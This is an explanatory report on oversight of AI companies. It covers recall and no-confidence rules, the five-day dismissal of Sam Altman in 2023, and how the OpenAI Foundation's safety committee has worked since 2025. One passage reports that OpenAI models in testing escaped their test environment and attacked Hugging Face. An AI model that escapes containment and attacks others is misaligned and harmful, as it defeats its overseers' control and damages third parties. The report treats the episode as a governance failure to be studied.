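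Recall can make officials responsive to the people who can remove them, but their decisions may also affect others. Joel Engardio, a member of San Francisco's governing board, supported a ballot measure to close a coastal road to cars, which almost 55% of the city's voters approved in 2024. The following year his district, where residents worried about traffic, recalled him with 62.7% of the vote. A company's leaders have a similar incentive to please whoever can dismiss them, whether that is investors, a founder or a nonprofit.

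### Germany's rule that a successor must be ready

Removing a leader also means choosing a successor. Until 2026, Californians made both decisions on one ballot. If a majority voted to remove an official, the replacement candidate with the most votes took over, so an official with 49% support could lose the job to someone with much less. Josh Newman, a Democratic state senator recalled in 2018, complained that his successor took office with only 31% of the vote, according to CBS News' *California Proposition 5 would change state recall elections. Here's what to know* (2026). In November 2026, voters narrowly approved Newman's proposal to separate the two decisions.

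Germany joins removal and replacement in a single vote. Under Article 67 of its constitution, the Bundestag, or federal parliament, can remove the chancellor only by electing a successor with a majority of all its members, a procedure called the constructive vote of no confidence. At least 48 hours must pass between the motion and the vote, and the president must then dismiss the old chancellor and appoint the new one.

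| Rule | What removal takes | How the successor gets the job | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| California until 2026 | A majority of those voting | Most votes on the same ballot | The successor has less support than the person removed |
| California from now on | A majority of those voting | A later election or an appointment, depending on the office | A gap or a temporary leader |
| Germany since 1949 | A majority of all members of parliament for a named successor | The same vote | A leader without a majority stays because opponents cannot agree |

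The German rule came out of the collapse of the Weimar Republic, the democracy that preceded Hitler. Under the Weimar constitution, both the president and parliament could remove a chancellor, as the Bundestag's *German parliamentarism* explains, and parliament did not have to agree on a replacement. After the election of July 1932, the Nazis and Communists together held more than half of the seats, so they could bring down any government, but they were never going to form one together.

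The Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of 25 August 2005* (2005) describes a committee meeting in December 1948 at which the drafters of the new constitution worried that their rule could leave a chancellor "sticking to his chair" after losing real support. They decided that it would be more dangerous to let parliament force new elections through a no-confidence vote without choosing a successor, and dropped that proposal from the draft.

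Members of the Bundestag have tried the procedure against a chancellor only twice in more than 75 years. In 1972 Rainer Barzel challenged Willy Brandt and got 247 of the 249 votes he needed, according to the Bundestag. Brandt stayed in office, but neither side had a working majority, and an early election followed. In 1982 Helmut Kohl replaced Helmut Schmidt with 256 votes. The small number of attempts might mean that the rule discourages reckless challenges, but Germany's parties have also been more stable than Weimar's, which may be part of the reason.

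Under this system, an unpopular chancellor can stay in office. *57 Prozent erwarten Koalitionsbruch* (F-NEWS, 2026) reports a poll in which 57% of Germans expected Friedrich Merz's government to end early. Removing him would still require 316 of the Bundestag's 630 members to vote for the same successor.

A company board could follow the German example by choosing a new chief executive before dismissing the old one. This would make the dismissal less disruptive, but the search would be hard to keep secret, and a chief executive who heard about it could rally employees and investors before the board voted.

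### Objections to recall

A common objection to recall is that it makes leaders short-sighted. Officials who could lose their jobs in any month have good reason to avoid policies that hurt first and help later. Ordinary elections already create this pressure. In 2005 the German chancellor Gerhard Schröder, whom voters had no power to recall, told parliament that his welfare reforms would hurt before they helped, and that his party had lost votes in every state election since adopting them. He arranged an early national election and lost office. Recall adds to this pressure, but how much is hard to measure because removal figures don't include the unpopular decisions that officials avoided.

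At an AI company, the pressure on leaders depends on who has the power to remove them. Investors might punish leaders for delaying a release to run more tests, while a body charged with protecting the company's mission would reward them for it.

Critics also fear that organised minorities will take control of the recall process. Newman had won his seat by 2,498 votes, and the California Republican Party paid for nearly all the signature gathering against him, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Just 3% of California recall elections actually work* (2017). In Mesa, Arizona, the conservative group Turning Point USA helped collect signatures against Julie Spilsbury, a Republican councillor who had endorsed a Democrat for president. Voters removed her, with 52.6% in favour.

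Low turnout makes capture easier. In November 2026, voters in Piqua, Ohio, recalled three city commissioners who had supported plans for a data centre. Turnout was 35.88%, according to WHIO-TV's *Voters approve recall of 3 Piqua city commissioners* (2026), so only about 18% of the electorate was needed for a majority. The recall result may still have reflected what the whole city wanted, since voters also approved a ban on building a data centre.

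A minority can force a recall vote but generally cannot decide it, as Newsom's opponents discovered. Even so, a forced vote takes up the official's time and money. Requiring more signatures would reduce the nuisance, but it would also protect bad leaders. Supporters of California's new system prefer a more targeted remedy, which is to take the replacement question off the ballot. CBS News' *Proposition 5 in California would change process for replacing recalled officials* (2026) quotes their argument that this removes the incentive to use recall as a shortcut to power. Opponents reply that it takes away half of the voters' right, because voters should be able to choose who comes next.

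Recall can also waste experience. After winning a sea battle in 406 BC, the Athenians executed six of their victorious generals for failing to rescue shipwrecked crews. Athens lost the war two years later. Nobody can know whether those generals would have prevented the defeat, but having executed them, Athens could not correct its mistake by reinstating them.

Milder removals can be reversed. The Athenians ostracised the statesman Aristides but brought him home early when Persia invaded, and he became one of the city's leaders again. Newman won his seat back in 2020. A successor can also turn out badly, whatever voters thought of the old leader's experience. San Francisco's mayor appointed a replacement for Engardio, but she resigned after a week, following questions about her past conduct as a business owner. Still, if experience were always reason enough to keep a leader, leaders would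 become harder to remove every year, which was Michels's complaint.

### When recall has worked

Recall has looked most useful where voters could check the complaint for themselves. In 2025, 82% of voters in Cleveland Heights, Ohio, chose to remove their mayor, Kahlil Seren. The organisers' complaints included late financial audits, which voters could confirm without knowing accounting, an incomplete budget, and three city administrators in three years.

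Who controls the procedure also matters. In Avenal, California, and Festus, Missouri, campaigners met the requirements for a recall in 2026, but city council members voted against the recall resolutions, so the campaigners had to go to court. The soviets were a far more extreme case, because the ruling party also controlled the elections.

Voters also need a credible replacement for the leader they remove, which Germany ensures by requiring them to name a successor first. They need some protection against their own mistakes too, which Athens provided by letting a court reinstate a general whom the assembly had rejected.

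An AI company's directors do not have to collect signatures, and there are few enough of them to question witnesses properly. But they still depend on what insiders tell them and struggle to find a successor, the two problems Michels described.

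## Why did OpenAI's dismissal of Sam Altman last only five days?

On Friday 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board announced that it had dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. By the following Tuesday it had agreed to take him back, and three of the four directors who had voted to remove him were giving up their seats.

Much of the detail became public only when a federal court in Oakland, California, heard Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Altman and Microsoft in spring 2026. The witnesses were under oath, but they were recalling events from years earlier, and some now run competing companies.

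### A board of six

The board belonged to OpenAI, Inc., the nonprofit that controlled the whole group, including the business that sold ChatGPT. Three of its six directors worked at OpenAI: Altman; Greg Brockman, the president, who chaired the board; and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. The other three were independent: Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University. None of the independent directors held equity in OpenAI, according to the company's announcement of Altman's departure (OpenAI, 2023).

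OpenAI, Inc. had no shareholders, so its directors chose and removed board members themselves. A majority of them could dismiss the chief executive and take away his board seat. Microsoft, by far the largest investor, had no board seat or vote.

The board had six members, so if Altman and Brockman were opposed, the other four all had to agree to form a majority. The board had been larger until several directors left in 2023. In the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, an online copy of parts of his testimony from October 2025, Sutskever said he had considered removing Altman for at least a year. He had not thought it feasible until those departures left a board whose majority was "not obviously friendly with Sam". One of the departed directors, the former congressman Will Hurd, later helped bring Altman back.

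The board relied on Altman and his managers for information. McCauley testified that OpenAI's structure could work only if its leaders kept the board informed, according to Piedmont Exedra, a local news site. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026) reports that Shivon Zilis, another former director, said the board had "voiced extreme concern" that the company released ChatGPT without telling it. Zilis is not a neutral witness, since she works for one of Musk's companies and has four children with him, but McCauley described a similar problem.

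### What Sutskever and Murati told the directors

Sutskever had discussed removing Altman "for a long time" with Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). He then took his concerns to the three independent directors. One of them, most likely D'Angelo, asked whether he had screenshots.

Sutskever wrote the directors a 52-page memo. On its first page he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", of undermining his executives and of setting them against one another. He sent it by email that disappears after reading, along with a similar memo about Brockman. He kept it from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to end the directors' discussions.

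Most or all of the screenshots came from Murati, who had complaints of her own. *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* (Field, 2026) describes a document from September 2022 in which Murati told Altman that constant panic and changing priorities were causing chaos. She asked him to bring his concerns to her directly so that she would not hear about them from others.

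Murati's most serious allegation was that Altman had not told her the truth about a safety review. OpenAI had an internal deployment safety board that reviewed new models before release. Murati testified that Altman told her the legal department had decided one new model did not need this review. She checked with Jason Kwon, the company's senior lawyer, whose account differed from Altman's. To be safe, she sent the model through the review (Peters, 2026, *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words*).

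If she is right, the safety check went ahead because a senior manager did not take the chief executive's word for it. The directors would probably not have discovered the problem themselves. Her account does not show that OpenAI released the model without review, although Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, argued that it did. Molo put his version to David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's side was paying $1,500 an hour. Schizer replied that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe.

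Sutskever's memo included this episode, which concerned a model called GPT-4 Turbo, but he testified that he never spoke to Kwon and did not know whether the model had gone through the review. He had also written that Altman was pushed out of running the start-up investor Y Combinator for similar behaviour. He got that claim from Murati, who was passing on a conversation with another executive, Brad Lightcap, and he did not ask Lightcap about it. When OpenAI's lawyer asked why he had not spoken to the people he named, he said that it had not occurred to him. He had suggested several people for the directors to interview, but he did not know whether the directors had interviewed them.

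Much of the evidence in the 52-page memo came through Murati, so the memo contained less independent evidence than its length suggested. The directors needed her to stand by it.

The directors had some experience of their own to compare with what Murati and Sutskever said. McCauley spoke of "repeated crisis events" that came from Altman's behaviour, and of real doubts about whether the board could trust what he told it. Toner described "a pattern of behavior" involving his honesty and his resistance to oversight, with "no one single cause", according to *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026). She thought Murati and Sutskever had materially strengthened concerns that the board already had.

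Altman rejected all this. He told the court he had not been trying to deceive the board and felt bad about the misunderstandings, according to California Insider's *Altman Testifies in OpenAI Trial, Fires Back at Accusations of Cofounder Musk*. He blamed miscommunication and a breakdown in trust. DW reports that Molo countered with testimony from seven former OpenAI officials who said Altman was not trustworthy. Seven is a lot, though some had fallen out with him and others had gone on to compete with him.

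### From Friday to Tuesday

The four directors signed the dismissal on Thursday 16 November and announced it the next day. They said Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board", which had made it harder for them to do their job, but they gave no examples. They named Murati as interim chief executive and said they expected a "seamless transition". Brockman lost his place as chairman and was supposed to stay on as president, but he resigned within hours. McCauley testified that the directors then heard reports of Altman and Brockman phoning employees to say there had been "an evil coup".

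As Sutskever remembered it, the executives told the board at a meeting after the dismissal that OpenAI would be destroyed unless Altman returned, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. Toner replied that it could be consistent. Her reply was logical, because the nonprofit existed to ensure that advanced AI benefited humanity, and a company that had gone badly wrong might be worse for humanity than no company. Sutskever accepted this for extreme cases, but thought OpenAI in 2023 was definitely not one of them.

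That weekend the directors also discussed merging OpenAI with its rival Anthropic, whose leaders would have taken over. Sutskever did not know which side had approached the other. He was very unhappy about the idea, but recalled that the other directors were much more open to it. Anthropic raised practical obstacles, and the talks ended almost immediately.

By Sunday the directors were negotiating with Altman about his return, but they could not agree with him on who should sit on the board. Fortune (2023) reports that Murati, still interim chief executive, moved to rehire him. The board replaced her that night with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming company Twitch, and said it stood by its decision to dismiss Altman. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, then announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new research team at Microsoft.

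On Monday employees published a letter threatening to follow Altman and Brockman to Microsoft unless the directors resigned and reinstated both men. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed it, and Field puts the final number above 750. Murati's name came first. Sutskever also signed, and said publicly that he regretted his part in the dismissal. Ortutay and O'Brien report that he later explained he wanted to keep the company from being destroyed.

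Shear didn't help the board much either. He threatened to resign unless the directors showed him evidence of wrongdoing, according to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter.

The two sides agreed late on Tuesday that Altman would return as chief executive and that Toner, McCauley and Sutskever would leave the board. D'Angelo would stay. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, would join as chairman, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, would join as a member. Altman and Taylor wrote in *Sam Altman returns as CEO, OpenAI has a new initial board* that Microsoft would get a non-voting observer and that the new board would oversee an independent review.

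The old directors won some concessions. Altman and Brockman did not immediately regain their seats, one of the directors who had dismissed Altman stayed, and outside lawyers would examine what had happened. But Altman had made the old board's departure a condition of his return. Molo also pressed him about letting Nadella vet the new directors. Zeff reports in *Elon Musk Had ‘Hair-Raising’ Idea of Passing OpenAI On to His Kids* that Altman said he had needed reassurance before coming back, and that the board that fired him had appointed its successors. The old board did formally appoint them, but by then nearly all of the staff were threatening to leave.

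### What the law firm concluded

Taylor and Summers hired the law firm WilmerHale in December 2023. Its lawyers interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of the findings and put Altman back on the board. It did not publish the report itself, as OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024) notes.

WilmerHale concluded that the old board's directors had acted within their broad discretion and that their public statement had accurately described their reasons. Taylor said they had acted in good faith. But WilmerHale also found that they had rushed, without warning any of the people whose support they needed, carrying out a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond. They had expected the dismissal to calm the company. In his deposition, Sutskever also called the process rushed and blamed the board's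 inexperience.

WilmerHale also concluded that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". This is a limited exoneration, since a board can dismiss a chief executive simply because it no longer trusts him, and hardly any conduct short of a crime would force it to. The new directors could reasonably read the same findings and decide to keep him.

WilmerHale also found that the dismissal did not arise from concerns about product safety or security, which is harder to reconcile with the trial. Murati's story about the safety board was in Sutskever's memo, and TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* reports that the release of GPT-4 in India was one of the warning signs that led to the dismissal. These accounts may both be right. The directors thought they could not rely on what Altman told them, and some of the disputes were about safety checks,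 but they do not seem to have thought that a particular product was dangerous. A board that has to learn about safety from its chief executive cannot easily separate doubts about his honesty from concerns about safety.

### A vague statement and a reluctant successor

Many people blamed the board's poor explanation, and there is good evidence that it mattered. Employees read a short accusation with no examples and had to weigh it against their own experience of Altman. Nadella found the statement unconvincing. He told the court that he suspected jealousy or miscommunication, and that the whole thing looked like "amateur city", according to California Insider's *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership With OpenAI*. Shear, whom the directors had just chosen, could not get enough evidence from them to satisfy himself. According to Quartz (2026), Altman said the directors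 gave him little justification either.

A fuller statement might have persuaded some employees to wait, but probably not Murati, who already knew most of what the board knew. That Sunday night, she texted Altman that the directors had explained all their reasons to her. She testified that she had pressed them for a better justification and had wanted Altman to stay, even though she thought he was causing chaos. She described her criticisms of him as "completely management related", but the directors had taken them as grounds for dismissal.

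It is not clear why the directors said so little. They may have wanted to protect their sources. Altman's texts that night show he was worried about lawsuits, and they may have been too. They could hardly have published Murati's evidence without her agreement, and Toner testified that Murati seemed "totally uninterested" in telling her team how much her conversations with the board had contributed to the decision.

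The lack of a successor did at least as much damage. The board named Murati to replace Altman in the document that dismissed him but, according to Toner, she did not want the job unless the board could make its decision look legitimate. Toner said that Murati was waiting to see which way the wind would blow and "didn't realize that she was the wind", meaning that Murati's own support would have made the decision look legitimate. Murati might well answer that it was not her job to defend somebody else's decision. She told the court that OpenAI was at "catastrophic risk of falling apart".

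A German-style rule requiring a named successor would not have solved this problem by itself. The board did name Murati, but it had no firm promise that she would defend the change. When she sided with Altman, the board had to find an outsider over a weekend. Most employees had never met the man it chose, who became the company's third chief executive in three days.

After his return, Altman wrote to staff that the leadership team was "clearly ready to run the company without me". If that was true, OpenAI could have managed without him as long as those leaders had been willing to try.

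### The share sale and Microsoft's offer

Employees also had money at stake. When the board dismissed Altman, OpenAI was arranging for them to sell shares to outside investors led by Thrive Capital, at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion. The dismissal put the sale in doubt. To use invented numbers, an employee who hoped to sell $1 million of shares and thought the chance of the sale going ahead had fallen from 95% to 45% would have faced an expected loss of $500,000 in a weekend. The independent directors had no shares, which made them freer to act on the mission but also meant they were imposing a large cost on other people without sharing it.

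It is hard to measure how much financial interest mattered, because employees who wanted Altman back for other reasons also stood to gain from his return. Sutskever testified that he was not worried about his equity that Saturday. His lawyer would not let him say what it was worth, but at the trial he valued his stake at about $7 billion, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026). He may well have been telling the truth, since he had voted for the dismissal while holding a large stake. Nobody has comparable evidence about the hundreds of other employees.

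More than nine in ten employees signed the letter, but this does not mean that nine in ten would have left. The first to sign took some risk. Once several hundred had signed, joining them carried very little, and anyone who refused would have had an awkward time explaining why to colleagues and, if Altman won, to him.

Microsoft made OpenAI employees' threat to leave much more believable. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, offered all of them jobs, and Altman was back within days, according to Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v. Altman Day 9* (2026). Within 24 hours of the dismissal, Microsoft had reportedly done the legal work for a subsidiary that could hire them, according to The American Bazaar. Microsoft's technology chief, Kevin Scott, publicly promised to match their pay. Employees who would not have resigned into unemployment or given up valuable shares for nothing could now threaten to leave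 at little risk.

The most direct evidence for this explanation is Toner's testimony, reported by California Insider, that Microsoft's offer "changed the calculus for us" about how best to serve the nonprofit's mission. Under the dismissal test described earlier, the offer meant that dismissing Altman would do more damage and would prevent less harm, since the nonprofit had no authority inside Microsoft. This explanation is more flattering to the directors than panic would be, but the timing supports it. On Sunday night Murati told Altman that the directors did not care if everyone quit. The directors gave in two days later, after almost all the staff had threatened to quit and Microsoft had offered them jobs.

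Altman seems to have regarded the Microsoft job as a fallback. On Sunday he texted Murati that he and Nadella had rejected D'Angelo's proposal for the board and needed to start preparing a "plan b". After his return he thanked Microsoft's leaders for being ready to take everyone in if the "primary goal" failed.

Microsoft also had a lot to lose. Nadella told the court that the company had taken on "a massive dependency on OpenAI", GeekWire reports, and that a mass departure would have been very bad for both companies. He said he had wanted to help the board get its employees under control. This suggests that Microsoft might have accepted a different chief executive if the directors had shown they could keep the staff, but they had no plan for keeping them.

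### Staff who thought the board was wrong

Many employees may have disagreed with the board. They had worked with Altman, most of them had seen no evidence against him, and they could see the company breaking up. In their letter, they mainly criticized the process and said that the board had undermined OpenAI's mission. An employee could believe everything in Sutskever's memo and still think that four directors should not have dismissed a chief executive without hearing his side.

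Concern about safety evidently did not lead people to support this board. That Monday, Jan Leike also publicly called on the directors to resign, six months before he quit over safety.

Some employees were uneasy about the result. Rosie Campbell, who worked on OpenAI's preparations for advanced AI, testified that she worried the new directors had less safety experience than the ones they replaced. But there is no sign that any large group of staff wanted the dismissal to stand. Sutskever had badly misjudged their mood. He told the lawyers that he had not expected employees to "feel strongly either way".

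The staff's revolt looks like a useful check on a hasty board if they were sincere and well informed, but it is doubtful that they were well informed. The directors relied on complaints that most employees had never heard, and the one person who could have confirmed many of them to the staff was the first to sign the letter. Employees are also not the people OpenAI's mission is supposed to protect, and they can be right about how to run the company while giving too little weight to its risks for everyone else.

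### Could a better-prepared board have held on?

A better-prepared board could have dealt with several of these problems. An outside lawyer could have interviewed Kwon, Lightcap and the others before the vote, so that the case rested less heavily on Murati. The directors could have asked her whether she would defend the decision in public, and looked for someone else if she hesitated. They could have waited for the share sale to close, or asked the investors to promise that it would go ahead under a new chief executive. They could also have given Nadella more than a few minutes' notice.

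But each of these steps would have meant telling more people about the plan, and the directors had reason to fear a leak. They had exactly the four votes they needed. Sutskever had at one point told Altman that he supported removing Toner from the board, after she published an article in October that criticised OpenAI and praised Anthropic. If Altman had learned of the plan, he might have persuaded one of the four to switch sides or removed Toner first. Sutskever blamed the hurry on inexperience, but a more experienced board with such a narrow majority might also have hurried.

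Some preparation needs no secrecy, because a board can do it while it still trusts the chief executive. The board can keep an up-to-date list of successors, talk to them regularly, hire its own lawyers, and set up a procedure for investigating complaints that is independent of management. It can also insist that future share sales do not depend on who is chief executive. OpenAI's new board took one such step in March 2024 by setting up an anonymous whistleblower hotline. These arrangements would have given the old directors better evidence and a successor less likely to desert them, and fewer employees would have had a financial reason to want Altman back.

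Microsoft's offer would have been harder to counter. California law voids nearly all agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor, so the board could not have forced anyone to stay. It would have had to persuade enough researchers that OpenAI was still worth working for without Altman. With Murati on its side and a case it could show to the staff, it might have kept enough of them to carry on, though probably as a smaller company. The directors would also have had to accept that some of those who left would work for Altman at Microsoft.

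## Has nonprofit control of OpenAI worked since the 2025 restructuring?

OpenAI's nonprofit still controlled the business after Altman's return, but investors wanted a more ordinary company, with shares and uncapped profits. In late 2024 they provided $6.6 billion that would become debt unless OpenAI made that change, according to The Conversation's *OpenAI has deleted the word 'safely' from its mission*. That December, OpenAI proposed ending the nonprofit's control of the business and leaving it to fund work in health care, education and science.

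The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in their states, objected. Both had authority over OpenAI's nonprofit because it is a Delaware corporation with its assets in California. The attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, which for OpenAI means "all of humanity" (Delaware Department of Justice, *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization*, 2025). In October 2025, after reviews lasting more than a year, the two officials let OpenAI restructure in return for 20 commitments. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, stayed in control of a new public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group.

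### The Foundation's powers on paper

The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) records the terms between California and OpenAI, and Delaware imposed nearly the same conditions. The Foundation holds a special class of the company's stock, Class N. While it keeps that stock, it alone can appoint the company's directors, and it can also remove them.

Other shareholders can remove directors too. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), by a group of advocates who had opposed OpenAI's original plan, explains that a two-thirds vote of shareholders is enough, although the other shareholders cannot remove more than a third of the board in any 12 months. The Foundation's own shares make this difficult. If it owns a fraction *s* of the voting shares and votes against a removal, the share of the other votes needed is

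(2/3) / (1 − *s*)

The Foundation started with 26% of the common equity, so a removal it opposed would need about 90% support from the other shareholders. Even then, the Foundation would choose the replacement.

The Foundation lost some direct control in the restructuring. In 2023 the nonprofit's board could dismiss Altman as chief executive on its own. The company's board now makes that decision, so the Foundation would have to persuade those directors or replace them. OpenAI also dropped its earlier promise that the nonprofit would govern any artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning roughly AI that can do most human work.

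The Foundation kept more control over safety and security. OpenAI Group's directors must consider only the mission when they decide these questions, while on other matters they balance it against shareholders' returns. This is a strong rule, but OpenAI has not published how it decides which questions count as safety and security. For example, a plan that would make a model cheaper to train but harder to monitor could go to the directors as a safety question or as an ordinary business one.

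The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) oversees safety in the development and release of models. OpenAI agreed to give it an "effective approval right" over the company's actions in this area, through a contract between the Foundation and the company. The committee can require safeguards or halt a release without proving that the company broke a rule, even if the model passes the company's own risk thresholds. But neither the contract nor the 2024 board resolution that defines the committee's authority is public.

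The committee's chair must not sit on the company's board, but can attend all of the board's meetings and receives everything its directors regularly get, plus anything else they get about safety. The Foundation also has a right to free access to the company's research, models and employees, as far as it reasonably needs this for its mission. If the two disagree about what the Foundation needs, the Foundation's board decides. This access may be more useful than the chair's right to attend meetings, because a board mostly hears what managers choose to present, and the committee could check that by talking to staff and examining models.

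The Foundation must approve certain changes, including a sale of the company, a new mission or new shares with votes on directors. It must also give California's attorney general 21 days' written notice before it agrees to a change of control or mission, a significant cut in its Class N rights, or a move of either headquarters out of California. The attorney general can hire experts at the Foundation's expense to examine the plan, and a notice that leaves out material facts does not count as filed. He cannot veto the plan, but the notice period gives him time to go to court.

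The committee has less protection than the Class N stock. The Foundation must give the attorney general advance notice of any material change to the committee's authority, but the memorandum sets no minimum notice period. The Foundation only has to send him changes to the committee's contract "promptly".

### Two formal delays

Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, chairs the SSC. When OpenAI made him chair in September 2024, the other members were Paul Nakasone, a retired general; Nicole Seligman, a former Sony executive; and Adam D'Angelo, who had voted to dismiss Altman.

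The best evidence of what the committee does is Kolter's May 2026 testimony in Musk's lawsuit, which Not For Private Gain (2026) quotes from the transcript. He said the committee had twice "sort of formally requested a delay of models", and that its questions and requests for more data had delayed releases many other times. He also said the company had not pushed back.

This is a real check, and more than OpenAI's critics might have expected. But Kolter didn't say which models the committee delayed, for how long or why. He also gave no dates, so the delays may have come before the restructuring. The lack of resistance could mean managers respect the committee, or that it asked only for delays they could easily accept. The number of formal requests may also understate the committee's influence, since managers who expect a refusal have reason to do more testing before they ask.

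Delaying a model is much easier than dismissing a chief executive. The earlier test for dismissal applies to delays too, but a delay does much less damage. If a model were postponed for a few weeks, the company would lose some revenue and goodwill, but it wouldn't have to find a new chief executive. The committee can therefore act on weaker evidence and change its mind if it turns out to be wrong.

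But a model can do harm before anyone proposes to release it. In July 2026, OpenAI models still in testing escaped their test environment and attacked another company, Hugging Face. The committee's authority covers development, so it could formally have demanded safer testing, but it is not publicly known whether anyone had told it about earlier escapes. OpenAI later said that the committee would oversee its investigation.

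### Nine people on both boards

The Foundation's board has 11 members, and nine of them, including Altman, also sit on the company's board. A majority is six, so if Kolter and Paul Christiano, the two who sit only on the Foundation's board, wanted to replace the company's directors, they would need the votes of at least four of those directors.

In *Our structure*, OpenAI argues that sharing directors helps the mission and commercial success "advance together" and avoids fragmented governance. This argument has some merit. A completely separate Foundation board would know less about the company, and a lack of information had badly hampered the directors who dismissed Altman.

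However, having the same directors on both boards also makes the Foundation's right of removal hard to use. Directors who approved a decision at the company are unlikely to use their Foundation seats to remove themselves for it. Everyone who holds both seats must take annual training on their separate duties, but the company's chief compliance officer helps give it.

Some directors also have business ties to OpenAI. The OpenAI Foundation announced in July 2026 that David Vélez, founder of the digital bank Nubank, and Robin Vince, head of the financial company BNY, would join both boards. Not For Private Gain points out that both companies are significant OpenAI customers. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, an assessment that critics of the 2025 deal wrote a year later, OpenAI also signed a $20 billion contract with Cerebras, in which Altman, Brockman and D'Angelo hold personal stakes. Bret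 Taylor, who chairs both boards, also runs Sierra, an OpenAI partner.

These ties don't show that any director put private interests first. Customers may want a safe product, and people who know the industry usually have interests in it. But the memorandum requires most of the company's directors to be independent and lets the company's board decide who qualifies. Altman is the only director who works for OpenAI, so the company easily meets a definition that excludes only employees.

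The Foundation is meant to guard OpenAI's mission, but it also becomes much richer if the company grows quickly. Its stake was worth about $130 billion at the restructuring and close to $200 billion by September 2026, and it will receive more shares if the share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Not For Private Gain worries that this financial interest could bias the committee towards speed. The temptation is weaker because the money would go to charity and not to the directors, but directors can easily persuade themselves that more money for good causes justifies a risk.

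Lévesque (2026) claims more broadly in *Public Good or Private Gain?* that the leading AI companies, whatever their structure, end up resolving tensions in favour of financial interest. The SSC's delays are evidence against the strongest version of this claim, but it is hard to say how strong that evidence is without knowing what the delays cost.

### Who does the committee's work?

The SSC's members are part-time directors. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation employed anyone to help them oversee the company, although it had hired people to run its grants. As of September 2026, the Foundation had no chief executive.

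The Foundation has been more visible as a charity. In March 2026 it pledged to give away at least $1 billion over the following year and said it would recruit an executive director to oversee its grants, according to WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026). Asked at the trial whether the nonprofit had staff working on AI safety research, Taylor said it was a "grantmaking organization" and that the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety".

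Taylor was answering a question about research, and it makes sense for the company to do most of the safety work. But the SSC exists because someone outside management has to check that work. If its members rely on the company's staff for every test and summary, the staff largely decide what the members know about a release they have formal authority to stop.

The memorandum requires the company to supply what the Foundation reasonably needs, and lets the Foundation's board settle any dispute about that. The *OpenAI Report Card* overstates this by saying that the memorandum requires the Foundation to staff the committee properly. If the committee is short of staff, the directors probably have the power to fix it. Either they have not asked for much help, or they have it and have not told the public.

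### Paul Christiano's appointment

The 2025 agreements gave the OpenAI Foundation a year to appoint a second director who did not sit on the company's board. In September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline, the Foundation announced that it had appointed Paul Christiano to its board. He also joined the Safety and Security Committee (SSC), and he attends the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer.

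From 2017 to 2021, Christiano led OpenAI's research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. He later founded the Alignment Research Center and worked on testing advanced models for the US government. He remains a government adviser, but in that role he will stay out of OpenAI matters and all model evaluations.

Christiano is much better able than most directors to judge a technical argument for himself, and he is less optimistic than one might expect of a company's new director. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the chance of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three, though he stressed that these were subjective guesses. He wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level, and that outsiders should judge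 companies by behaviour and results they can verify.

The *OpenAI Report Card* suggests that the appointment was partly public relations, since it came soon after the Hugging Face attack. That may be so, but a company that only wanted good publicity could have found someone less likely to criticise it. The Foundation said in its announcement that people prepared to challenge prevailing assumptions made its governance stronger.

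The appointment changes the SSC more than the Foundation's board. OpenAI had originally said that an existing director would give up a seat on the company's board, but it added a newcomer instead, so nobody had to leave. Christiano can ask better questions about a release, and people would notice if he resigned in protest. But he has only one of 11 votes on whether to remove anybody.

### The critics' verdicts

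Not For Private Gain went through the 20 commitments one by one in September 2026, shortly before Christiano's appointment.

| Verdict | Commitments | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Compliant | 5 | The Foundation's power over directors, the SSC's power to halt releases |
| Presumed compliant | 8 | Meetings with the attorneys general, notice of key changes |
| Partially compliant | 1 | Reducing risks to teenagers |
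| Uncertain or not yet due | 3 | The annual report, a second Foundation-only director |
| Potentially noncompliant | 3 | The mission-only rule, resources for the Foundation, independent directors |

The critics could confirm only a quarter of the commitments. They presumed OpenAI was keeping another eight because they saw no sign otherwise. Even the three "potentially noncompliant" verdicts are largely inferences. The attack on Hugging Face, for instance, shows that OpenAI's safeguards failed, but directors who cared only about the mission might also have failed to foresee it.

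The *OpenAI Report Card* concludes that OpenAI met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control but not their intent. That seems fair for the boards, because OpenAI did what it had promised but still left nine of 11 directors with two sets of duties.

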